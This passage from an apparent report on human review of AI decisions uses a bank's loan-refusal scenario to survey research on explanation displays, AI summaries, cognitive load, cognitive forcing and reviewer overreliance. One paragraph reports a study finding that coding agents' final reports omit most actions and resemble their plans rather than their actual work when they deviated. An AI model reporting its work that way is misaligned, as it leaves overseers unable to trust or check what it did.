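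A top-five list changes with each applicant, while a fixed set contains factors the bank chose because they predict well on average. The top-five list is therefore more relevant to the case, but it can separate interacting factors, for instance by listing a fall in income and leaving seasonal work in the remainder. *Incremental XAI* (2024) describes cutting the number of factors as the most common way to reduce an explanation's cognitive load, and notes that this limits what the explanation can express.

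### Using a simpler model

If the bank made its decisions with a five-factor model, the officer could see everything that went into the score, but the decisions might be worse. If the bank kept the 40-factor model and used the simpler one only to explain it, the reasons she read might not be the real ones. She could notice this if the screen showed both scores. For example, if the 40-factor model refused an applicant at 593 points and the five-factor model gave the same applicant 612, she would know that the explanation was incomplete.

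In *COGAM*, Abdul, von der Weth and colleagues (2020) looked for a compromise between two kinds of model. A sparse linear model uses a few factors and gives each a single weight, which a screen can show as a bar. A generalized additive model (GAM) has a separate curve for each factor. A curve could show that an extra $5,000 of income matters a great deal for a poor applicant and hardly at all for a rich one. COGAM starts with the curves, smooths some of them, turns others into straight lines and drops the weakest factors.

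The researchers measured load by counting "visual chunks". They divided a curve wherever it switched between rising and falling, so a curve with three turning points had four chunks. They then timed 305 people as they memorised charts of four, eight or 12 factors. On the resulting scale, a straight line with its own graph counts for about 1.8 times as much as one chunk of a curve and about 1.5 times as much as a bar.

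The reading times only weakly support counting turning points. In the researchers' fitted equation, people took longer when there were more curved graphs, but for a given number of curved graphs, more chunks went with slightly shorter reading times. The two counts rose almost together in the study, so the researchers merged them into one measure. The result supports showing fewer curves more than it supports smoothing the ones that remain.

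Abdul and colleagues also used four sets of data, including house prices and wine quality, to calculate how much accuracy a simpler explanation would lose. With some data, a version of COGAM was about as accurate as the full GAM and had a cognitive load as low as the sparse model's, but with other data, lower load meant lower accuracy. On one set of house prices, the sparse model was slightly more accurate than the full GAM. So the bank should measure how much accuracy a simpler model would lose on its own loans before assuming that it must be worse.

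In the main experiment, 398 people each studied one of the three kinds of explanation for a model that predicted house prices in Boston. They read COGAM about as quickly as the sparse model and faster than the full GAM, and they remembered it better than the full GAM. The researchers then put the charts back on the screen and asked how much the price would change if a factor changed. Errors on these questions were smallest with the full GAM, larger with COGAM and largest with the sparse model.

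The second result is more relevant to the officer, who has the explanation in front of her and doesn't need to memorise it. Some participants found the bars hard to use because they had to multiply the numbers themselves, whereas they could read an answer off a curve. The 398 participants were also unusually good with charts, since they were the only ones of the 1,858 people who attempted the study to pass its graph-reading test. They had to understand the model but didn't have to notice when a prediction was wrong.

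### Summarising the file in words

A language model could turn the roofer's application, bank statements and letters into one paragraph. The officer could read it easily but would have no total to check it against. If the paragraph left out his trade, the remaining sentences would still make sense, so she might not notice the omission.

Omissions are common in AI-written medical summaries. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) cites three audits of AI scribes, which draft a doctor's notes from a recorded consultation. Omissions made up between 54% and 86.3% of all errors in these audits. In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, ten physicians gave 147 sets of comments on AI summaries of patients' records. Most of the feedback was positive, but physicians reported missing information more often than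 invented information. One summary did contain a dangerous substitution, describing a patient's narrowed heart valve as "severe" when it was recorded as "moderate".

Human summaries also leave out information. *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries* found that GPT-4's summaries of simulated patient records were less likely to omit important information than clinicians' summaries. The clinicians included more relevant information overall and received slightly higher ratings, 7.39 out of 10 against 7.00. They took a median of just over seven minutes to read each record before writing. A bank that rejected AI summaries because of omissions could therefore end up with human summaries that omit important information more often.

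The kind of information a summary tends to omit may matter as much as how often it omits something. *Patient-Centered Summarization Framework for AI Clinical Summarization* reports that the models it tested captured personal, emotional and value-based information poorly. The equivalent in a loan file might be a letter in which the roofer explains that he was in hospital in July. A summary of his finances could easily leave the letter out because it contains no financial figures, yet it would change the meaning of several of the figures in the file.

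An AI system's summary of its own work can omit even more. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, compared the final reports of coding agents, which write and run software for a developer, with automatic logs of what the agents did. Across 5,851 sessions, a report mentioned about one action in 11, and a language model that saw only the report could reconstruct roughly a fifth of the log. Many actions, such as opening a file, are routine, and a good report should skip most of them. But reports covered no more of the log in sessions that later needed human correction. The further an agent had departed from its stated plan, the more its report resembled the plan instead of the work, so a reviewer relying on the report would be worst informed about the sessions that most needed checking.

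### Whether reviewers of summaries miss more errors

The closest evidence comes from *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026). They studied Magentic-UI, an agent that carries out tasks in a web browser and shows its user a long record of its steps. In one study, 12 people used three shorter displays to judge whether the agent's answers to questions were correct. One was a flowchart of the agent's process, another was built around citations, and the third, called a specification, summarised the content in terms of what the task required.

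People found the most errors with the specification and the fewest with the flowchart. When they accepted a wrong answer, they often said the agent had followed a reasonable process. The flowchart made that process easy to see but hid mistakes in carrying it out. For example, an agent can sensibly plan to look up a museum's ticket prices and then read the wrong line of the page.

The researchers then built an interface that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, and tested it on 12 people against the original display. With the new interface, participants found errors faster, by about 0.65 standard deviations, but their accuracy did not improve meaningfully. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right, by about 0.85 standard deviations. The study may have been too small to detect a moderate change in accuracy in either direction. It gives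 the bank no reason to expect officers to miss more errors with a shorter display, but it suggests that their speed and confidence would be poor evidence that the display works.

### Making omissions visible

Asking a reviewer to look for omissions may not be enough, at least when the reviewer is another AI system. Fox and colleagues gave AI judges pairs of medical notes that were identical except for one error. The judges scored the flawed note lower in 79% to 94% of pairs when the error was an added or altered statement, but in only 50% to 63% when it was an omission, where random choice would give 50%. Rewording the instructions or taking several votes did not raise detection of omissions to a usable level.

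The AI detected omissions better when it first listed the facts established in the consultation and then looked for each one in the note. One version of this method flagged 24.6% of the notes with omissions and raised false alarms on 2.7% of complete notes. Another flagged 36.9%, with false alarms on 6.2%. Human reviewers may not share the AI's difficulty with omissions, since Fox and colleagues cite a study with planted errors in which physicians caught omissions about as often as objective errors.

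A bank can apply the same idea before anyone writes a summary, by replacing the free paragraph with answers to fixed questions about income, trade, season, illness and expected work. Unanswered questions could be marked "nothing found in the file", so the officer can see what is missing. *Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models* describes a similar system for patients with heart failure, which answers a set list of questions and links important details to the original documents. In a pilot, physicians who relied on these summaries often finished their review faster without becoming less accurate.

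The links let the officer check facts in the summary, and the fixed questions show her which expected facts are missing. She would still miss a decisive fact that none of the questions covered, so she needs access to the documents themselves.

### Grouping the factors

Grouping the factors leaves out the least information. The bank could put the roofer's 40 factors under headings such as income, debts and payment history, with a subtotal for each. But large figures within a group can cancel out. A subtotal of −2 for income looks unimportant, but it could consist of −40 for a recent fall and +38 for high earnings over the year. If the screen shows the additions and deductions separately, the officer can see that this group deserves a closer look.

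An experiment with 20 intensive-care doctors suggests how much a better arrangement can help. The doctors answered set questions by searching the records of patients who were said to be bleeding, using either the hospital's standard electronic record or a new display that grouped the data by body system and prioritized the most valuable items. The table gives medians, and the task load comes from a questionnaire on how demanding the work felt.

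| Measure | Standard record | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Data points per patient | 1,008 | 102 |
| Task load | 58 | 38.8 |
| Time for the first patient | 145 seconds | 93 seconds |
| Time for the fourth patient | 112 seconds | 54 seconds |
| Errors per doctor | 2 | 0.5 |

The new display both grouped the data and left out about 90% of it, so the experiment cannot show how much each change helped. The designers also built it around what intensive-care doctors need to know, and the questions came from a familiar kind of emergency. A doctor treating a patient with an unusual problem might have needed one of the 900 missing items. For the bank, the result supports designing the screen around the officer's questions, but it doesn't show that she would catch more wrong refusals.

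People may not notice the benefit of a better screen. In *Association of the Usability of Electronic Health Records With Cognitive Workload*, physicians who used an enhanced version of a health record scored 98% on simulated tasks, against 68% for those who used the ordinary version. Most of the gain came from tasks involving patients who had missed a follow-up appointment. Both groups took about the same time, and their workload ratings did not differ significantly. If the bank chose a screen by asking officers which one felt easier, it could overlook such an improvement.

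### Symbols, graphs and numbers

More information can take less time to use if people can see how it fits together. In *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2025) asked 142 students to choose the better of two uncrewed vehicles for a series of missions. The students considered how soon each vehicle would arrive, how easily others could detect it and how much fuel it would use. The importance of each measure varied by mission, and route conditions such as traffic changed the figures. In half the missions, a system also recommended a vehicle, and it was right 82.5% of the time.

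One group received no extra information. A second saw bars with the system's final figure for each measure. A third saw the same bars, plus a symbol for each condition the system had taken into account and the number it had added or subtracted.

| Extra information | Time for a correct decision | Workload out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.2 seconds | 51.3 |
| Medium (bars) | 19.9 seconds | 59.3 |
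| High (bars, symbols and calculations) | 15.7 seconds | 52.9 |

Students were faster with the high level than with the medium level and found it less demanding, and accuracy did not differ significantly between the two. Gegoff and colleagues think the simple symbols made the extra information quick to process. But the high level may also have helped because it showed the calculation. After each choice, students in both groups had to say whether the system's information had been accurate. Those who saw only the final bars had to redo the calculation to judge this, while those with the symbols could check the calculation against the map one condition at a time. The experiment did not test these explanations separately.

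At either level, the extra information made students more accurate only when they also received a recommendation. The recommendations improved their choices but made them slightly worse at judging whether the system's information was accurate (93% correct instead of 94%). An officer who sees the model's refusal from the start may likewise check the figures behind it a little less carefully.

Graphs can also help people learn what the factors mean. In *An investigation of the role of some person and situation variables* (2017), people learned to predict an outcome from several factors, shown as either graphics or numbers. They learned better with graphics, with fewer factors and with a larger working memory. People with a larger working memory also gained more from graphics, so the bank should not rely on charts to make up for differences in officers' working memory.

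A picture can combine several readings into a pattern that staff recognise. *Cognitive Ergonomics*, a review of ways to reduce load in outpatient care, describes a simulation in which a monitor showed anaesthesia staff a patient's readings as a human-like figure. They were 78% more likely to identify the cause of an emergency than with the standard display. Similarly, the roofer's income might work better as a line graph over 24 months than as 24 numbers, because the officer could see it dip every winter.

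### Showing details in stages

Under progressive disclosure, a screen starts with a simple view and gives more detail when the user asks for it. Springer and Whittaker (2018), in *Progressive Disclosure*, recommended this after two studies of a program that rated how positive or negative a text was. One version showed only a gauge for the whole text. The other also coloured each word to show how it had affected the rating.

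In the first study, 74 people tried both versions. Beforehand, they expected the one with coloured words to be more accurate, but afterwards 37 chose each version as the one they would use again. Some found the colours distracting, although workload ratings did not differ. Nearly a quarter of those who preferred the plain gauge wrongly believed that it took the context of their writing into account. Both versions used the same model, which only added up scores for individual words. People could see the model's mistakes in the coloured words but not in the gauge, so the gauge left them with too high an opinion of the model.

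In the second study, 12 students saw the coloured words either as they typed or only after they pressed a button labelled "How was this rating calculated?" Four of the 12 thought the colours and the gauge disagreed. Some had counted more green words than red ones and expected a positive rating, but one strongly negative word could outweigh several mildly positive ones. Showing points beside the words might have prevented this confusion, as the remainder line does for the café owner.

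Springer and Whittaker suggest that users may benefit from a simple first view that hides potential errors while they form a rough idea of how the system works. That may suit someone curious about the mood of a diary entry, but it would be a poor starting point for an officer whose job is to find errors, especially since she may never open the second view. Participants in Alex Chan's lending experiment similarly often skipped the explanation.

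The bank could instead use the first view to show any deduction large enough that removing it would reverse the refusal. For the roofer, the view would show the deduction for his fall in income, together with his trade and the month. For the café owner, who is only seven points short, it would show four deductions. The other factors could stay behind a button marked with their number and their total, so that the officer knows how much of the score she has not examined.

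## Whether the reviewer should judge quickly or deliberate

Once the roofer's income, his trade and the month are side by side on the screen, the bank still has to decide whether to let the loan officer go by her first impression or make her work through the file and record a judgement before she sees the model's score. Some psychologists have argued that longer thought makes complex decisions worse, although it seems safer.

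In the research on that claim, people made their own choices without a machine. The later studies, on task complexity, mental workload and cognitive forcing, are closer to the review of AI decisions because in most of them people received AI advice that was sometimes wrong.

### The claim for unconscious thought

Dijksterhuis, Bos and colleagues (2006), in *On Making the Right Choice*, proposed that people should think consciously about simple matters and leave complex ones to unconscious thought, meaning thought that continues while they attend to something else. They argued that conscious thought can follow exact rules but can handle only a little information, so it does worse as the number of facts grows. They thought unconscious thought was less precise but did not have this limit.

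In their first experiment, people read about four imaginary cars, each with four or 12 attributes. Three-quarters of the best car's attributes were good, compared with half for two of the others and a quarter for the worst. Some participants then thought about the cars for four minutes before choosing. The rest spent the four minutes solving anagrams, knowing they would have to choose afterwards. With four attributes, the people who thought about the cars usually picked the best one, but with 12 they did poorly. The anagram group did about equally well with either number.

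The same pattern appeared in a second experiment, in which people rated the cars instead of choosing one. Dijksterhuis and colleagues also asked 49 students about things they had recently bought. Students who had thought longer about a simple product were more satisfied with it (a correlation of 0.57), while those who had thought longer about a complex product were less satisfied (−0.56). A survey of 54 shoppers at a furniture shop and a department store gave similar results. But a satisfied buyer has not necessarily chosen well, and people may think longest about purchases they already have doubts about.

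Only the experiments with cars had a right answer, which a person with a pencil could have found by counting good points. With 12 attributes, the best car had nine good points, the next two had six each and the worst had three, and no attribute changed the meaning of another. The difficulty was that there were 48 facts, 12 for each of four cars. *Complex Choices Better Made Unconsciously?* (Bownds, 2006) reproduces a critique from the journal *Science* that the statements about the cars were easy to confuse and would interfere with one another in memory during four minutes of reflection. If the critics are right, the experiment is little evidence about a bank officer who can look at the file again.

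The groups in the first experiment were also small, with 18 to 22 people in each. Suppose that half of all people would pick the best car whatever they did for four minutes. The standard error of the difference between two groups of 20 would then be

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 20 + 0.5 × 0.5 / 20) ≈ 0.16

Two groups would differ by more than 16 percentage points about one time in three, through chance alone.

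### The replication and the defenders' reply

Later experiments had mixed results. Across 61 of them, distraction had a small but statistically significant advantage on average. In *On making the right choice*, Nieuwenstein, Wierenga and colleagues (2015) combined a meta-analysis of earlier results with their own large replication, and concluded that there is no reliable support for the claim that a short distraction leads to better decisions than deliberation.

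A positive average can be misleading if researchers publish the small studies that find an effect but not the ones that don't. A funnel plot can help check for this by plotting each study's result against its precision. Small studies should scatter widely on both sides of the average. If most of them fall on the favourable side, some unfavourable ones are probably missing. Nieuwenstein and colleagues considered publication bias in their analysis, so they did not treat a small positive average as conclusive.

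Defenders of the theory replied that the advantage is real but appears only under certain conditions, such as people knowing during the distraction that they will make a choice later. In *The unconscious thought advantage* (2012), Nieuwenstein and van Rijn used a meta-analysis of such conditions to try to produce the effect, but reported further failures. In *A critical review and meta-analysis of the unconscious thought effect* (2015), Vadillo, Kostopoulou and Shanks reported that attempts to show the effect in medical decisions also had inconsistent results.

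The advantage might still appear under conditions no one has tried, but a bank could not base a procedure on that possibility. Even if the theory were correct, much of the officer's work would need conscious attention. Dijksterhuis and colleagues accept that people cannot do arithmetic or follow strict rules without it. Solving anagrams for four minutes would not help an officer notice that the roofer's declared income is a twelfth of his bank deposits.

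### When giving reasons does harm

The case for distraction is weak, but more deliberation may not always help. In 1991 the psychologists Timothy Wilson and Jonathan Schooler asked students to rate strawberry jams. Students who first analysed why they liked or disliked each jam agreed less with expert tasters than students who just tasted and rated them. Wilson and Schooler proposed that people think of the reasons that are easiest to put into words, then adjust their preferences to fit.

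Deliberation can also make people's evaluations of the same object less consistent over time, according to research cited by Dijksterhuis and colleagues.

Most of what matters in a loan file is already in words and figures, unlike the taste of jam. Still, an officer who must enter three reasons for upholding a refusal may write down the first three that come to mind. Once she has written an easy reason such as "recent fall in income", she may give it more weight than it deserves. The bank could reduce this risk by asking for a fact and its location in the file, which she would have to look up.

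In 1987, Kenneth Hammond and his colleagues directly compared intuitive and analytical judgement in highway engineers. The engineers assessed the appearance, safety and traffic capacity of roads, and the researchers varied the form of the task to encourage one approach or the other. The engineers' intuitive judgements were often as good as their analytical ones, or better. How well they did depended partly on whether their way of thinking suited the task.

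A bank should therefore be wary of making its officers calculate everything. A misplaced decimal point can make a calculated answer ten times too high, while an experienced officer's rough impression might be slightly off but is seldom that wrong. The officer could use arithmetic to compare the roofer's declared income with his deposits, and her experience to judge whether his spring contract looks like those roofers normally sign.

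### Conditions for trusting intuition

Experience does not always produce good intuition. In 2009, Daniel Kahneman, a psychologist who studied errors of judgement, and Gary Klein, who studied how firefighters and other experts make fast decisions, set out two conditions under which they would both trust intuition. The environment must be regular enough for the available clues to predict what happens, and the person must have had enough time and good feedback to learn those regularities. They did not accept confidence as a substitute, because people can feel sure of a judgement when neither condition holds.

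An officer who judges from scratch whether an applicant will repay meets these conditions only in part. Missed payments and high debts predict trouble, so lending has some regularity. But feedback on approved loans is slow, and the lender gets none on applicants it refuses.

Predicting the model's score easily meets both conditions. The formula is the same for every applicant, and the officer sees the score as soon as she opens the result. After a few hundred files, she may be able to predict the model's scores very well. This could mislead her when she looks for mistakes, because a refusal that fits the model's usual pattern will feel right even if the pattern is unfair to roofers.

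The officer has much less chance to learn to sense when the model is wrong. Clerical errors can occur in any file, missing facts differ from one applicant to the next, and the bank may change the model before she has learned its weak points. She also seldom finds out that she has upheld a bad refusal. Some errors do recur, such as deductions for a seasonal fall in income. If the bank told its officers about every successful appeal, they might learn to recognise those errors at a glance. Without such feedback, an officer's feeling that a refusal is sound is weak evidence that it is.

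### How researchers measure the complexity of a review

Telling which reviews need more thought is hard without a measure of their complexity. In *A Missing Piece in the Puzzle*, Salimzadeh, He and Gadiraju (2023) reviewed 127 articles on people making decisions with AI and found that very few accounted for complexity in their task design. They adapted a scheme that separately measures how many pieces of information a person must process, how many steps the task has, and how much either of these changes during the task.

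Under this scheme, the AI system's output counts as a piece of information, and an explanation adds at least one more. The roofer's file grows from 40 pieces of information to 41 when the officer sees the score, and to 43 if the screen also lists the main factors with the points for each. By this count, the model's help makes the task larger, even if it makes the decision easier.

The scheme also allows for factors that people must consider together. If n factors are all related, it counts every combination of them, which gives 2ⁿ − 1 pieces of information. The roofer's fall in income, his trade, the month and his insurance would count as 2⁴ − 1 = 15 pieces. This fits Halford's findings better than a plain count of factors.

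Salimzadeh and colleagues called a task highly complex if it had more than nine pieces of information, a threshold they took from Miller's estimate of how much people can hold in mind. This threshold is useful for sorting experiments, but not as a limit for an officer who can look back at the file. They also count steps across all the cases in a session, so 50 simple files can look more complex than one difficult file.

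Their review reports conflicting results from earlier experiments. In one, people working with an AI system did worse when they could see more factors. In another, which compared two levels of complexity, participants performed about the same at both, apparently because they learned as they went.

### Overreliance on demanding decisions

*Dealing with Uncertainty* (Salimzadeh, He and Gadiraju, 2024) reports a later experiment in which 258 people planned trips with an AI system's help. The researchers varied how much information the tasks involved and how unpredictable the outcomes were. On complex and uncertain tasks, people relied on the AI more, but they were worse at relying on it only when they should. Their trust in the system did not change. If loan officers behave the same way, a bank could not detect the problem by asking them how much they trust the model.

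People do not always defer to the AI when a task is hard. Salimzadeh and Gadiraju (2024), in *When in Doubt!*, had participants work in pairs and found that complexity and uncertainty made them less accurate and more likely to disagree with the AI. Having a partner may have made it easier to reject the AI's answer, but rejecting it did not prevent the drop in accuracy.

In *Measuring the Effect of Mental Workload and Explanations on Appropriate AI Reliance*, Zhang, Ketenci Argin and colleagues (2024) used electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through scalp electrodes, to measure how demanding each decision was for the person making it. Their analysis covers 34 people, who tried to recognise objects in 240 blurred or noisy images. Each person had six seconds to choose one of four answers, then saw the image again with the AI's answer and made a final choice.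 The AI was right 80% of the time. For half of the images, a heat map also showed which parts of the image had influenced the AI's answer.

Mental effort tends to strengthen slow "theta" waves near the front of the head and weaken "alpha" waves further back, so the researchers used the ratio

workload = theta power at the front / alpha power further back

The researchers used software to sort each person's decisions into high and low workload. The results matched their earlier division of the images into easy and hard 79% of the time. Some disagreement is reasonable, because people may find different images hard.

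People with the AI's help were more accurate than either people or the AI alone on low-workload decisions, but less accurate than the AI alone on high-workload ones. The odds that people correctly kept their own answer rather than adopting a wrong one from the AI were only about a tenth as high when workload was high. For example, if they kept the correct answer 90% of the time on easy images, they would keep it about 48% of the time on hard ones. People did not adopt significantly more of the AI's correct answers on hard images, so they had not simply decided to follow it every time. The heat maps had no significant effect.

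Part of the fall may come from how Zhang and colleagues counted overreliance. They included cases where a person switched from one wrong answer to a different wrong answer from the AI, but left out cases where the person kept the first wrong answer. People start with more wrong answers on hard images, so the measure can fall even if they are just as likely to switch. The invented figures below show this for 100 wrong answers from the AI.

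| What the person does | Low workload | High workload |
|---|---|---|
| Starts right and keeps the answer | 81 | 45 |
| Starts right and switches to the AI's answer | 9 | 5 |
| Starts wrong and switches to the AI's answer | 5 | 25 |
| Starts wrong and keeps the answer (left out) | 5 | 25 |
| Share of counted cases with a correct answer kept | 81 / 95 = 85% | 45 / 75 = 60% |

In both columns, people give up one in ten of their right answers and half of their wrong ones. The result still falls from 85% to 60%, because they recognise fewer of the images to begin with.

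Telling an officer to resist the model will not help much if she has no good answer of her own. The participants had all decided before they saw the AI's answer, and they still made many mistakes by following it on demanding images. An officer who does not know that roofers earn less in winter is in a similar position, and she needs that fact first.

The images were hard because they were unclear, whereas the roofer's file is hard because its factors depend on one another. The six-second limit also left no time for long deliberation. So the experiment shows that asking for a decision first can fail on difficult cases, but it doesn't show how an officer would do with ten minutes and a complete file.

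### Decide first, wait or ask

Cognitive forcing is any step that makes a reviewer think before accepting an AI output. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, compared three such steps in an experiment with 199 people recruited online. Participants looked at pictures of meals and had to choose the ingredient with the most carbohydrates, then replace it with something similar in flavour but lower in carbohydrates. A simulated AI suggested what to replace and gave reasons. It picked the wrong ingredient in a quarter of the meals.

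In the "update" design, people made their own choice first, then saw the AI's suggestion and could change their answer. In "wait", they saw a message for 30 seconds saying that the AI was processing the image. In "on demand", they saw the suggestion only if they pressed a button. Other participants saw the suggestion and its explanation immediately, in some cases with a note of how confident the AI was, and another group had no AI. Each person tried two of the designs.

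The table shows how people did at finding the right ingredient to remove.

| Result | No AI | AI shown immediately | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct on all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | n/a | 64% | 48% |

Forcing reduced overreliance by a quarter and more than tripled the share of correct answers when the AI was wrong. But people still followed nearly half of the AI's mistakes, and people without AI did much better on the same meals. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment gives the bank no evidence for choosing one over the others.

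The overall score hardly changed, which suggests that forcing had a cost on the other meals. If a quarter of the answers were wrong, the figures imply that people were right about 72% of the time on correct suggestions when they saw them immediately, and 67% with forcing. This is a rough calculation, and a difference of five points could be due to chance. It does show what a bank needs to measure. Suppose forcing raises correct decisions by 19 points when the model is wrong and lowers them by five points when it is right. If the model is wrong in 5% of cases, then for every 10,000 files

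gain = 500 × 0.19 = 95

loss = 9,500 × 0.05 = 475

The bank would make 380 more mistakes in total. Forcing long deliberation would be worthwhile only if missing one of the model's errors did more than five times as much harm as rejecting a correct output. That may be true for some decisions, but this threshold is a good reason not to force long deliberation on every file.

Forcing also made the system seem more complicated, with an average rating of 2.95 out of 5, compared with 2.64 when people saw the suggestion immediately. People trusted and liked the forcing designs slightly less, though neither difference was significant, and they did not find the task more difficult. People who rated a system higher for trust and preference tended to do worse when its suggestions were wrong, so a bank that chose the design its officers liked best might choose the one that lets the most errors through.

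Buçinca and colleagues also examined whether forcing helps people more if they have a high "need for cognition", meaning that they enjoy mental effort. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of people who got both the ingredient and its replacement right from 2% to 11% among those with a high need for cognition. Among the others, the share rose only from 3% to 6%, which was not significant. The gains in finding the ingredient alone were similar, from 8% to 29% in the first group and from 9% to 26% in the second. Forcing may help most people notice an error but do less to help those who dislike mental effort correct it.

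The three steps make different demands on a loan officer, even though they had similar results with pictures of food. Deciding first gives her an answer to compare with the model's, as in the apartment experiment, where people estimated prices before seeing the model's predictions. A 30-second wait is simple to add, but she may spend it on something else, and over 200 files it adds up to an hour and 40 minutes. Asking for the output lets her choose when to see it, so she could press the button before reading anything.

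### Questions about an AI system's plan

A more specific question may help reviewers more than a pause. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested two kinds of question with AI writing assistants. These assistants may show a plan of the steps they will take before showing a draft. People can accept a plan as uncritically as any other output, especially if it looks coherent.

In the experiment, 214 participants reviewed plans and drafts for writing tasks such as analysing a set of product reviews. Before judging the draft, one group answered short questions about the plan's assumptions, and a second answered questions about how the result would change if an important step were different. A third group answered both sets, and a fourth answered none. Another 12 people tried the questions while thinking aloud and then compared them in interviews.

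The questions about assumptions reduced overreliance the most and did not increase cognitive load. Combining them with the "what if" questions had no clear benefit and may have done harm. But participants thought the "what if" questions were more helpful. As with the pictures of meals, users' opinions were a poor guide to which design prevented errors.

Ghosh and colleagues studied writing, so the bank would have to test whether the result applies to lending. It plausibly might, because an officer asked "Would he still be refused if his income had not fallen?" has to predict the model's decision, and she could do that correctly without noticing anything wrong. Asking her "What does this deduction assume about his income?" leads her to consider whether the fall is permanent, which she can check against last winter's bank statements. A second set of questions about the same refusal would take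 more time and might distract her from the assumption that matters.

### Evidence in place of a recommendation

The bank could also withhold the model's decision and show the officer only the evidence for and against it. Tim Miller, a computer scientist, proposed this kind of approach in 2023 and called it Evaluative AI. He argued that a recommendation makes people start from the machine's answer, when they would do better to examine the possible answers themselves.

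Kornowicz (2024), in *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*, tested part of this idea with 375 participants in Germany. Participants read 20 facts about four real people, such as their age, education and working hours, and estimated the probability that each person earned more than the median income. Some participants had no help, some saw the AI's estimate, and some saw both the estimate and the AI's evidence for and against a high income. The rest could see only the evidence, and had to press buttons to see it.

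Kornowicz measured accuracy with the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, coded as 1 or 0. If an officer gives the roofer a 30% chance of repaying and he repays, her score for that case is (0.3 − 1)² = 0.49. If she had said 80%, it would be 0.04. Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

| Help received | Brier score | Seconds per estimate |
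|---|---|---|
| None | 0.200 | 41 |
| AI's estimate | 0.173 | 41 |
| Evidence | 0.185 | 56 |
| Estimate and evidence | 0.201 | 57 |
| Evidence on request | 0.230 | 52 |

The differences in accuracy were not statistically significant, so the study does not show that evidence on request makes people less accurate. People with evidence took longer without any clear gain, but they did not report a higher cognitive load. In the group that had to ask for the evidence, 63% opened both sides every time.

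When participants described how they had decided, those without AI mentioned an average of 3.1 facts about the people they were judging, while those who could request evidence from the AI mentioned 1.6. The second group may have let the AI do some of their thinking, even though it made no recommendation. But people do not always describe their own reasoning accurately, and the second group also had the AI to write about.

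An earlier experiment by Le and colleagues, which Kornowicz describes, was more favourable. People judged house prices from six factors, and showing them evidence instead of a recommendation improved their decisions without taking more time. They could see some evidence from the start and had fewer factors to consider. Kornowicz's participants were laypeople who made only four estimates each, and the AI was not much more accurate than they were. The two results give no firm answer for a bank with 40 factors.

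Evidence from the model also has the model's faults. In Kornowicz's experiment, the evidence consisted of each factor's contribution to the AI's estimate. The bank's version would therefore list the roofer's fall in income as evidence against him and would not mention his spring contract. Zhang and colleagues describe an AI that avoids part of this problem by guiding pathologists to the areas of an image they should examine, without suggesting whether the tissue is cancerous. A bank's software could similarly point the officer to the income figures and the contract, and leave her to interpret them.

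### A rule for quick and worked judgements

No experiment has tested a rule for deciding which files an officer may judge quickly, so a bank would have to try one on cases with known answers. The evidence suggests that she could make a quick judgement if all of the following are true:

- She can check the facts that decide the case on one screen, and none of them changes the meaning of another.
- The score is far enough from the limit that no single deduction could reverse the decision.
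- The applicant has not reported anything that the model leaves out.
- On similar past cases, officers who judged quickly caught as many errors as those who took longer.

Every other file would need a worked judgement. Before the officer sees any scores, the software would have to sort the files using the known interactions and the applicant's answer to a question about expected changes. An officer who feels uneasy about a file in the quick group should be free to move it. Her unease may come from something she has noticed but cannot yet name, and looking again takes only a few minutes.

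For a worked judgement, she would go through these steps:

1. Read the file without the score, then record whether she would lend and which fact matters most.
2. Open the model's decision and the deductions that account for it.
3. State what the most important deduction assumes about the applicant, and check that assumption in the file.
4. Make the final decision. If it differs from her first one, record the fact that changed her mind.

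The first step works only if she cannot guess what the model decided. If the bank sends her only refusals, hiding the score makes little difference, because she already knows the decision. The bank would need to mix in some approved applications, which would add to her work but also let her catch loans the bank should not make.

Under this rule, an applicant with a score of 430, several missed payments and debts larger than his annual income could have a quick review if the figures on the screen match his documents. The roofer would need a worked review, because his fall in income depends on his trade and the month, and he has a contract that is not included in the model's data. Suppose the officer starts by recording "refuse, income has fallen". When she opens the score, it also supports refusal, and she could easily stop there. The third step would still require her to check his bank statements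 for last winter, where she would find the same fall, followed by a recovery in the spring.

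## Whether expert reviewers have the same limits

The bank could give the roofer's file to a lender who has financed tradesmen for 20 years. She may recognise "roofer, February, income down" as one familiar situation and go straight to the contract, while a trainee considers each fact separately. But experience does not remove every limit. The expert handicappers and clinicians in earlier studies also became more confident without becoming much more accurate.

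Most older research on experts concerns judgements they made on their own. In the recent medical studies, professionals saw an AI system's output and could reject it, which is much closer to the officer's job.

### Few factors or many

The psychologist James Shanteau argued in 1992 that experts use about as few factors as novices do, but judge better because they pick the relevant ones. On this view, a lender with 20 years' experience and a trainee each look at perhaps five things in the roofer's file, but the lender includes the roofer's trade, while the trainee may include something less relevant, such as his respectable address.

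The view that experts use many factors at once draws on chess research. In 1973, William Chase and Herbert Simon showed players a position from a game for a few seconds and asked them to rebuild it from memory. Strong players placed many more pieces correctly than weak ones, but lost most of this advantage when the pieces were arranged randomly. Chase and Simon concluded that strong players had learned to see familiar groups of pieces as chunks. A lender who had learned the common patterns in loan files could likewise consider many factors while holding only a few chunks in mind.

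If so, her advantage should be greatest on ordinary files. A file that contains a clerk's mistake may be more like the random board, because its facts do not form a pattern she knows. She might notice the lack of a pattern and suspect that something is wrong, but we cannot learn whether she would from an experiment on memory for chess positions.

Experts can also let the meaning of one factor depend on another. In *Analyzing the Expert Judge*, Slovic (1968) had two stockbrokers rate how much various shares were likely to grow, using 11 factors from financial reports. Both brokers relied to a substantial extent on patterns among the factors, instead of just adding them up. An officer should likewise consider the roofer's fall in income and his trade together. But the finding does not show that using these patterns made the brokers' ratings more accurate.

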